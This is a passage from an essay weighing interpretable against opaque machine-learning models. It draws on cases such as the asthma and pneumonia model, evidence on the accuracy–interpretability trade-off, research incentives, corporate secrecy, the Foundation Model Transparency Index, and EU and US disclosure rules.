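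This explains why, in Breiman's table, the forest is barely better than the tree at diagnosing diabetes, a noisy problem, but far better at recognising letters and digits. It doesn't explain the result for glass, where even the forest often fails but the tree does much worse. Rudin's other objection may apply there. Breiman's program, CART, dates from 1984 and builds a tree one branching point at a time, without optimising the whole tree. Newer programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, so a poor result from CART doesn't prove that no good tree exists.

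A more general reply starts from Breiman's own observation that many different models often predict about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting formulas will be almost as accurate as the best one. Breiman used the effect to criticize statisticians who drew conclusions from a single formula. Semenova, Rudin and Parr use it to argue that an accurate simple model is likely to exist.

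Let L(f) be the error of model f. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

R = { f : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε }

Let R be the set of models that are almost as accurate as the best one. Suppose R contains a complicated model and every model within a certain distance of it. If there is a simple model within that distance, it is also almost as accurate as the best model. The larger R is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Noise tends to enlarge R. When luck decides many outcomes, complicated models fit accidents in the training data and do worse on new cases. Developers respond by restricting how complicated a model may be, and a larger share of the remaining models are about equally good.

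The lender's 40I + 30D is such a model, since it makes the same decisions as the original formula. But the mathematics guarantees such a model only if a simple one lies close enough to a good complicated one, and developers have to search their own data to find out whether one does.

Experiments mostly support Rudin on tabular data. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and which hospital patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They measured accuracy by AUC, which for pneumonia is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5.

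| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Generalized additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| The same with selected pairs of features | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (another opaque combination of simple models) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on pneumonia and almost tied for first on readmission. For pneumonia it had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 features and ten for pairs of features, and doctors could view each term as a graph. That is much more than a person can keep in mind, but doctors could still review them all. Reading the whole readmission model would be much harder, because that data had thousands of features.

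In 2025, Kruschel and colleagues tested seven kinds of additive model against seven other common models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

In 2022, Bell and colleagues measured how well people understood models for two public policy problems, for instance by asking them to anticipate a model's output. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and understanding, and people sometimes understood the black boxes as well as the supposedly interpretable models. A lender that uses an additive model may therefore lose no accuracy, but it would still have to test whether applicants understand the model.

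Interpretability can improve performance. From 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from trouble tickets and electrical records, some of which dated from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, but power engineers could understand the regression model. Their comments helped Rudin's team correct the dataset and refine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate.

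Rudin accepts, however, that enormous neural networks dominate image and language processing, and the most capable models in both fields are still opaque.

However, Rudin's argument depends on how noisy a problem is, and the format of the data is only a rough guide to that. Reading "I owe £9,000 on two credit cards" involves little noise, but predicting whether the writer will repay a loan involves a lot. A lender that needs a complex, opaque network to read the text could still use a short formula to make the decision, as in a concept bottleneck model, so the whole process need not be opaque.

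### Whether testing is enough

The best-known case against relying on test scores comes from a mid-1990s project involving several American institutions. The project's goal was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. They reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and led by about 0.02 on another, which Caruana and colleagues used in a later comparison.

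Researchers on the project were also testing a program that learned rules. It was less accurate, but people could read the rules, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls asking the project's doctors about this. They considered asthma a serious risk but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing problems early and go to hospital sooner, where doctors often send them straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

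A model that had learned this pattern might have advised sending asthmatics home, where they would not get the care that kept them alive. The team could have repaired the neural network, for example by removing asthma from its inputs or training it without asthmatic patients, but they decided against using it because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. The network might have learned a similar pattern about pregnant women. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one number.

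More testing of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care, and 30% would die at home. The hospital's records reflect only the 5%, in both the training set and the test set. A network that rates asthmatics as low-risk therefore scores better than one that rates them as high-risk, and a larger test set would make that advantage more certain.

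The lender has a similar problem. It learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records can't show whether applicant A would have repaid. A model that wrongly refused everyone like A could still do very well on a test made up of past borrowers.

Two decades later, the additive model of the same patients also learned that asthma lowers risk. Caruana and colleagues could see this on one of its graphs, and could delete the term or redraw its graph. They also found that a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease appeared to lower risk, probably for the same reason. The rule learner had missed these patterns. Caruana believes the old neural network had learned them, although nobody has shown this directly.

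The later discoveries support the decision not to use the network, but they also slightly weaken the case for readable models, because people can miss a fault in a model they are able to read. Logistic regression was readable in the 1990s and presumably had a weight for chest pain, yet the team noticed that problem only when they saw the additive model's graphs.

London reads the story differently. The network correctly predicted who dies under normal hospital care, which is what its training data recorded. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who can safely stay at home. He would therefore approve each model only for the uses in which it has passed a test, as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Caruana agrees that the right answer depends on the use. An insurer estimating how many patients will survive would want a model to rate asthmatics as low-risk.

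This reply is good in principle, because a trial in which the model decided who went home would have measured the right thing, but it might have harmed asthmatic patients before anyone found the problem. The team discovered the mismatch between their data and their purpose because a program showed them a rule that looked wrong. Thinking carefully about the data could also have revealed it, but apparently hadn't.

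A more general limit of testing is that developers can't try every possible input. David Bau's *In Code We Trust?* (2017) points out that even 1,000 yes-or-no inputs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. This matters less for average performance, which developers can estimate from a random sample. If a model passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3/n of such cases, however many combinations are possible. After 3,000 successes, that is one case in a thousand.

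The calculation works only if future cases come from the same source as the tests, and Bau's stronger objection is that they often don't. Governments, businesses and technology change, and people who want to beat a system look for inputs that make it fail. Bau concludes that people need understandable rules to anticipate what a model will do in situations nobody has tested.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) offer a different reply to London in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. They argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one. For example, a model that could prevent 100 deaths would prevent only 50 if doctors ignored it half the time, fewer than a model that could prevent 80 and was always used. The strength of this argument depends on what doctors actually do, and the MYCIN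 survey recorded only what they said they wanted.

It also matters whether a person makes the final decision. In a review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations.

Mathematics provides the clearest example of trust without understanding. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It also published a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Mathematicians can accept the result without knowing how the models found it, or even following the proof. They do have to read the formal statement of the theorem to make sure it matches the conjecture.

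Lean makes this possible by checking the output itself. A model that was wrong nine times out of ten would still be useful if a checker rejected every mistake. No program can similarly confirm, before a pneumonia patient goes home, that going home is safe. Even in mathematics, the method covers only part of the work. By the Xena Project's count, about 45% of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI had posted earlier that month came with code for checking the proofs, so someone has to check the rest another way.

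### Whether explanations can come later

People who accept an opaque model because it passed its tests may still want an explanation for other reasons. Rudin's general argument that explanations of opaque models must be unfaithful applies mainly to surrogates, but experiments have found faults in other kinds of explanation too.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two simple checks for saliency maps. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them. In both cases, an explanation of what the original network had learned should change a great deal. Plain gradients passed both checks, but guided backpropagation failed the one with random weights, and its maps still mostly traced the outlines of objects.

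The lender's formula shows why such a failure is serious. If someone replaced the 40, 20 and 30 with random numbers and an explanation method still gave applicant A 40 points for income and 0 for debt, the method could not be using the formula. Passing is weaker evidence, because a method that returned random noise would also give a different output each time without explaining anything.

Later work by Adebayo and colleagues, in 2022, is more relevant to the pneumonia case. They planted misleading signals in images, trained networks to rely on them, and tested whether feature attributions, concept methods and methods that find influential training examples would reveal the signals. None worked well if the user didn't already know which signal to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, like a blurred background. Some attributions also suggested that a network relied on a misleading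 signal when it didn't.

The pneumonia team would have needed help under these conditions. Researchers can use a concept method such as TCAV to test whether a model relies on a concept they already suspect, but nobody on the project suspected chest pain.

The checks that practitioners use may not catch such failures. Of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 15 compared explanations with expert knowledge, 13 relied on sanity checks and 12 used quantitative measures. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge can lead developers to reject a faithful one. If an explanation had correctly shown that the neural network treated asthma as protective, doctors would have found it implausible, and a developer might then have blamed the explanation instead of the model.

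Post hoc methods probably do better on tabular data. If the neural network had learned the asthma pattern, a partial dependence plot for asthma would very likely have shown it. Plots for all 46 features would have taken about as much reading as the additive model's 56 graphs. But the plots would have left out the network's interactions between features, while the 56 graphs make up the whole additive model.

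Some defenders of opaque models don't think explanations help much. In a paper described by HealthExec, Boris Babic and colleagues point out that an explanation only approximates the black box, which still makes the decisions. They argue that requiring such explanations in health care has fewer benefits and more drawbacks than most people think. Rudin has much the same complaint, but she would replace the black box with an interpretable model, whereas Babic and colleagues would keep it and rely on evidence that it is safe and effective. If they are right about explanations, the case for performance first depends almost entirely on testing.

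LeCun's examples from engineering don't help much here. Scientists eventually explained the steam engine, and they may one day explain today's neural networks. Such an explanation would be good for science even if it came decades later, but applicant A needs reasons in time to contest the refusal.

### Where the argument works

The three claims hold for different tasks.

| Task | Is the most accurate model opaque? | Can testing show that it is reliable? | Can developers add good explanations? |
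|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting death or repayment from a table | Often not | Only if the records show what would happen under the new decisions | Partly |
| Labelling everyday photographs | Yes, at present | Yes, while new photographs resemble the tested ones | Not dependably |
| Giving open-ended advice in text | Yes, at present | Only for the kinds of request people have tested | Not dependably |
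| Proving theorems in a formal language | Yes, at present | A checker can verify each proof | Not needed to trust the result |

No row of the table supports the whole argument. Explanations work best on tabular data, where developers often don't need an opaque model. They do need one for data such as images and text, but explanations are least dependable there, so the model's users have to rely on tests.

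Measured performance is good enough for formal proofs and for a program that sorts holiday photographs, where mistakes do little harm and people can see them. It is a poor basis for decisions such as sending patients home or refusing loans, because the decision changes the outcome or prevents anyone from observing it. Most of these decisions also rely on noisy predictions from tabular data, for which an interpretable model is often about as accurate as an opaque one.

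Developers of such systems should therefore begin with an interpretable model and measure how much accuracy, if any, an opaque one would add. On the pneumonia data, the 1990s networks scored roughly 0.86 and the additive model 0.858, a difference too small to justify using a model that nobody could check for another error like the one involving asthma. On the project's other dataset, the networks beat logistic regression by 0.09. A gap that large over an additive model would be harder to dismiss, but Caruana and colleagues did not report how an additive model would have done on that dataset.

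## What research and companies rewarded

Developers have had little incentive to start with an interpretable model and switch to an opaque one only if it is clearly more accurate. Researchers built their careers largely on measured performance, whatever they thought of the arguments for trying interpretable models first. Companies also competed on performance, and had other reasons to keep the details of their models secret.

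### Contests with a single score

Much of the progress in machine learning comes through what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task framework. Organisers publish training data, competing teams use it to build models for the same task, and a referee runs every model on a hidden test set and reports the scores. Because the teams never see the test set, they can't do well just by memorising answers.

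The method spread partly because funders distrusted work they couldn't measure. In the 1960s, John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research on machine translation and concluded that fashionable theories of language impressed researchers more than good translations did. Government funding almost disappeared for decades. When DARPA returned to the subject in the late 1980s, it made teams compete on shared data, and a government standards agency kept the test set and scored the results. According to Liberman, error rates in such contests fall by a steady percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements, until they level off.

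The single score therefore guarded against research that sounded convincing but didn't work. Explanation research could use a similar safeguard, since people tend to prefer explanations that match their intuition. But a contest that scores only accuracy doesn't reward a model for being understandable. Suppose the lender publishes the records of 10,000 past borrowers, withholds another 2,000, and counts how often each model correctly predicts whether a withheld borrower repaid. A decision list gets 1,600 right (80.0%) and a neural network gets 1,608 (80.4%). The network wins, even though applicant A can't follow it and its lead could easily be luck. If the two models disagree about 100 borrowers, the network was right on 54 of them and the list on 46.

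The most influential contest was the ImageNet challenge, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could suggest five labels for each photograph, and it made an error if none was correct. The best entry of 2011 had an error rate of about 26%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network with 60 million parameters and reached 15.3%, while the runner-up had 26.2%. Neural networks, which much of the field had neglected, now clearly worked far better on this task, and other teams soon switched to similar networks. By 2015 the winning error rate was below 4%.

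Even research into how these networks worked was judged by the same score. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus wrote that nobody clearly understood why the networks performed so well. They developed a way to picture what each layer responded to, used the pictures to find weaknesses in the 2012 network, and built a new one with a lower error rate.

Intelligibility has no agreed score. Predicted labels can be checked against true ones, but there is usually no list of correct explanations, and how understandable an explanation is depends on who reads it. Researchers can calculate some measures of quality without involving people, so a contest could use them. However, *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compares such measures with ones based on human participants and finds no correlation between them. A team could therefore win a contest based on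 calculated scores without helping anyone understand a model. Experiments with planted answers, such as the captions that Kim and colleagues wrote into pictures, come closer to a fair contest, but they test faithfulness only on artificial cases.

In 2018, the credit scoring company FICO held a contest that asked teams to build an opaque model of loan repayment and explain it. People judged the explanations. A team that included Cynthia Rudin instead entered a model that was readable throughout and about as accurate as an opaque one.

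### What influential papers valued

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied what researchers present as good about their work. They took 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, and marked every property that a sentence presented as desirable, which gave them more than 3,500 annotated sentences. Six values dominated:

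| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization (doing well on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Authors often used general words such as "success" and "progress" to mean accuracy. About two thirds of the papers mentioned no need outside the research community, and 98% mentioned no potential harm from the work.

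Interpretability and transparency were much less common. In a side experiment, Birhane and colleagues trained a program to recognise each value that at least 20 of the annotated sentences expressed, and neither was among them. Each must therefore have appeared in fewer than 20 of the 100 papers, possibly far fewer. "Understanding (for researchers)" was included, but it covers questions such as how a training technique affects performance, not whether a user can follow the model.

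The ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately on which values a paper expressed (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but they agreed well on which values were most common. The sample ends in 2019 and skips 2017, when NeurIPS published Lundberg and Lee's paper on SHAP, one of the most cited works on explanation. It also covers only highly cited papers, which show what the field admired rather than what a typical researcher did.

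The rise in corporate authorship does not explain the emphasis on performance, which was already nearly universal when most of these papers had no corporate author. Only four papers in the whole sample did not uphold performance. The share of papers with a corporate author rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% a decade later, and the share with an author from a big technology company rose from 13% to 47%.

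Broader studies have had similar results. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) used word lists to search 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer vision researchers stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. The study doesn't show how often abstracts mentioned interpretability, because it wasn't one of the ten values searched for. Jiang and colleagues drew those values from a sample of 100 abstracts, so interpretability was probably too rare in that sample to get its own category.

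*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) reviewed 200 papers on language and images. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same source as the training data. The model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk would have passed such a test. Only 31 papers calculated whether the differences between models were statistically significant, so small gaps like the one in the lender's contest often went unchecked. The paper also points out that researchers who treat a model as no more than its predictions overlook how useful it might be to understand the model. Research on testing also paid little attention to interpretability. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) found that 38.7% of the papers it collected tested whether models were correct, while fewer than six tested interpretability.

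Explanation research nevertheless grew quickly. Gilpin and colleagues described a "surge" of work in 2018, and Moshkovitz and colleagues later found hundreds of papers at three conferences, so researchers could clearly build careers on explaining models. But the field's usual rewards seem to have influenced what they produced, since most of those papers proposed a new method and few included a user study. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), an essay on interpretability, had complained that conferences would publish supposedly interpretable algorithms but not papers about what that claim meant. This preference may be one reason the surveys have so many methods to classify and so little evidence about which ones help.

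### Trade secrets and the GPT-4 report

A company that discloses its model may be giving it away, especially if the model is simple. Once competitors know that the lender's formula is 40I + 20D + 30ID, they have no reason to pay for it. The lender may also worry that applicants will manipulate their results. An applicant who knows the formula could move debts into a relative's name and qualify as having low debt without being any more likely to repay.

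Courts have sometimes accepted secrecy even when someone's freedom was at stake. A Wisconsin judge saw COMPAS scores before sentencing Eric Loomis to prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company treated its method of calculating them as a trade secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, but it said a score must not decide a sentence and required future reports to warn judges about the secrecy.

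Developers of language models were fairly open at first. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters (175 billion) and listed the main sources of training data. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company withheld the model's size, architecture and training method, the computing power used to train it, and how it had assembled the data, citing competition and safety. OpenAI also published detailed test results in the report, including a score around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam.

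Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more pressing of the two reasons at the time, and that safety would matter more as models grew more powerful. OpenAI also said it planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

Secrecy can make AI safer, most clearly when it covers a model's weights. A developer can't recall weights after publishing them, and anyone who has them can train the model further to remove its safeguards. Details of training methods could also help a less careful competitor catch up. But safety doesn't justify withholding everything. Someone planning an attack would gain nothing from learning how much water a data centre used or what a company paid the people who labelled its data. Secrecy also harms safety, because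 outsiders can't check a developer's claims. Since companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet anyway, it seems fair to ask them to justify secrecy separately for each kind of information.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that serve many purposes. Researchers from Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it reveals the size of its training data, the energy it used for training, or how many people use its products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents the third edition and compares it with the earlier two.

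| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Original 100 | Revised 100 |
| Who gathered the information | Researchers | Companies | Companies for 7, researchers for 6 |

The index's method changed between editions, so the sharp rise and later fall in average scores may not reflect changes in transparency alone. In 2023 the researchers used only what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, and companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This was a real gain in disclosure, but it happened largely because the researchers had asked for the information.

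For 2025 the researchers made several indicators stricter, added new ones, and scored four companies for the first time. The project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists scores of 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. These newcomers pulled the overall average down. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell much less, from about 55 to about 49.

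That smaller fall still includes some large changes. IBM's and Writer's scores rose, while the other seven companies' fell. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* singles out Meta, which dropped from 60 to 31, and Mistral lost 37 points. Stricter indicators can't explain every loss. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, and companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

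In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's creators, hopes that comparing companies will motivate them to improve. The 2025 results suggest that customers matter more. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which may need information about a model before they can use it. Five members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

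OpenAI's silence about GPT-4's size is no longer unusual. Six of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, scored zero on the indicators for basic model information, which cover size and architecture. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so these scores may not apply to newer models.

None of the 100 indicators measures whether anyone can explain why a model gave a particular output, so even IBM's score of 95 reflects only disclosure.

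### What open weights leave out

Developers that publish their models' weights score higher on the index on average than those that don't, but the difference comes partly from IBM and AI21 Labs, which average 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are much more influential, average 30. These three publish their weights but disclose little about the data and computing power behind them.

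What a company releases affects which explanations outsiders can produce. With the weights, they can compute gradients, train sparse autoencoders and study neurons. Much of the recent work on neurons used open models from Alibaba and Meta. But without the training data, outsiders can't trace an output to the examples that caused it. If a lender's open model refused an applicant because of a pattern in old loan decisions, researchers might find a neuron that responds to debt but not the records that produced it.

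Secrecy about data also makes companies' published performance scores harder to trust. The common task method works only if the test set stays hidden, but developers now train models on huge collections of internet text, which may include the test questions and their answers. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A high score could therefore partly reflect memorized answers, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much. People who argue that testing can replace understanding have a particular reason to want companies to publish this information.

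### What developers must now disclose

The EU's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. Since August 2025, developers who put a new general-purpose model on the European market have had four main duties:

- **To regulators:** keep technical documentation and supply it on request. It covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, computing power and energy use.
- **To companies that build on the model:** explain its capabilities and limits.
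- **To copyright holders:** adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- **To the public:** publish a summary of the content used for training.

Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first duty covers most of what OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report, but the information goes to regulators, who must keep trade secrets confidential. Limiting disclosure this way is a sensible answer to the worry about helping competitors or attackers. Independent researchers, however, still get only the public summary, which lists large datasets and the websites that supplied the most text. Because it doesn't list individual documents, they can't use it to determine whether a particular test question was in the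 training data.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and basic information about its architecture and use, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators.

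Two California laws took effect in January 2026. One requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The other, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and a report with each new frontier model.

These rules concern how developers build and test models, so they wouldn't tell applicant A much about a refusal. The AI Act's separate duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Older laws are more useful to A. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons, and EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions.

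In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what that entitlement means. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their personal data. If a company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests. The court added that a complex formula would not be enough, but that saying how different personal data would have changed the result might be. A lender could therefore probably comply by telling A that low debt would have led to approval, but not by sending A the weights of a neural network.
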